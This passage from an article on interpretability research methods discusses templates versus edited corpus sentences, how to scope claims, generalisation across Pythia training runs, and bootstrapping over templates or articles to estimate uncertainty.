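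Confidence intervals can be misleading here because they usually reflect only sampling noise. In the example, the templates would typically give a 95% interval of about 2.44 to 2.56, which is narrow but excludes the effect in ordinary text, 2.0.

Adding more templates can reduce the mismatch between the average effect measured on templates and the average effect in ordinary text, but adding more pairs per template can't. Suppose that a researcher draws constructions at random from ordinary text and turns each into a template, and that the average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 1. With four templates, the typical mismatch is 1/√4 = 0.5, whether each template produces ten pairs or ten thousand. With 100 templates, it is 0.1. In practice, researchers tend to choose constructions that are easy to turn into templates, so the improvement may be smaller.

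### Saying where a claim holds

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state exactly what quantity they measure, what intervention they use and when the conclusion should carry over to other settings. Their checklist for papers includes a line that begins "This applies to" and adds "and not beyond". It also has a line for listing what the researchers varied to test whether the result was robust, such as the prompt template.

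Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on models' internals to find out how often papers claim too much. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. This figure is uncertain because language models did the classification, with some human oversight in the main analysis. When seven models rated the claims using the same instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The researchers attribute the problem to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable results.

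Some researchers take the more pragmatic view that an interpretability method is good if it succeeds on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if there is reason to expect the same success elsewhere. This seems right for templates. A direction that changes the verb in every templated sentence may still fail in a newspaper article, and testing it on more sentences from the same template won't reveal the problem.

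A claim limited to one model and one task may still be too broad. The checklist gives "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement" as an example of a suitable scope, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of templates with almost separate circuits for that model and task. A result from one group might not hold for the other. It is more reliable to name the templates or corpus and then test the result on a different set.

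The choice of model also affects how well findings generalise. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that researchers rarely say which population of models their findings are about. He studied attention heads that focus on the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training runs per size, each from a different random start. In all four sizes, the heads typically began to attend strongly to the previous token after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied more. A claim about when such heads develop is therefore likely to generalise better than a claim about where they are.

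Trott used ten natural stories of about 1,000 words each, and the heads behaved very similarly in all of them. Some properties of a model may therefore depend little on the choice of text, at least among texts of the same kind.

### Choosing a design

Edited corpus sentences are usually better for measuring an average effect in ordinary text if the property is common and the edits are reliable. Grammatical number is very common in Spanish, but the edits are only 70% accurate.

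Templates make more sense than corpus sentences for studying a rare construction, or for an experiment that patches a vector at one exact position. Researchers can also select only corpus sentences whose two versions have the same number of tokens. This makes patching easier but changes the population of sentences, since it may exclude long or unusual words. Researchers should report how many sentences they dropped.

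Researchers can also combine the two designs by using templates to find the layer and word position where an effect is strongest, then measuring it there in edited corpus sentences. If the results differ, putting the template's nouns into the corpus sentences would help show whether the nouns or the surrounding words are responsible. It is best to hold out some templates and corpus sentences for the final test, because a layer chosen for its large effect in one sample will probably have a smaller effect in another.

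Whatever the design, readers need to know which population the texts represent. For a corpus, that includes knowing the type of text, which words were eligible for editing and any filters used. For templates, the number of distinct frames matters at least as much as the number of pairs.

Researchers should also report how accurate the edits are, preferably as judged by several people. They should count edits that change nothing separately from ungrammatical ones, which do more harm, and give the accuracy for each direction of the edit, such as singular to plural and plural to singular.

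The results should also include a rewording baseline, with both the average change in the vectors and the typical size of the individual changes.

Researchers can report the spread of the individual effects by dividing the squared length of the average effect by the average squared length of the individual effects. To estimate the uncertainty, Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling the data with replacement and rerunning the whole analysis on each sample. If a corpus contains many sentences from the same article, researchers should resample whole articles. If the sentences come from templates, they should resample whole templates, because even a thousand sentences from one template provide very little evidence about the effect in another.
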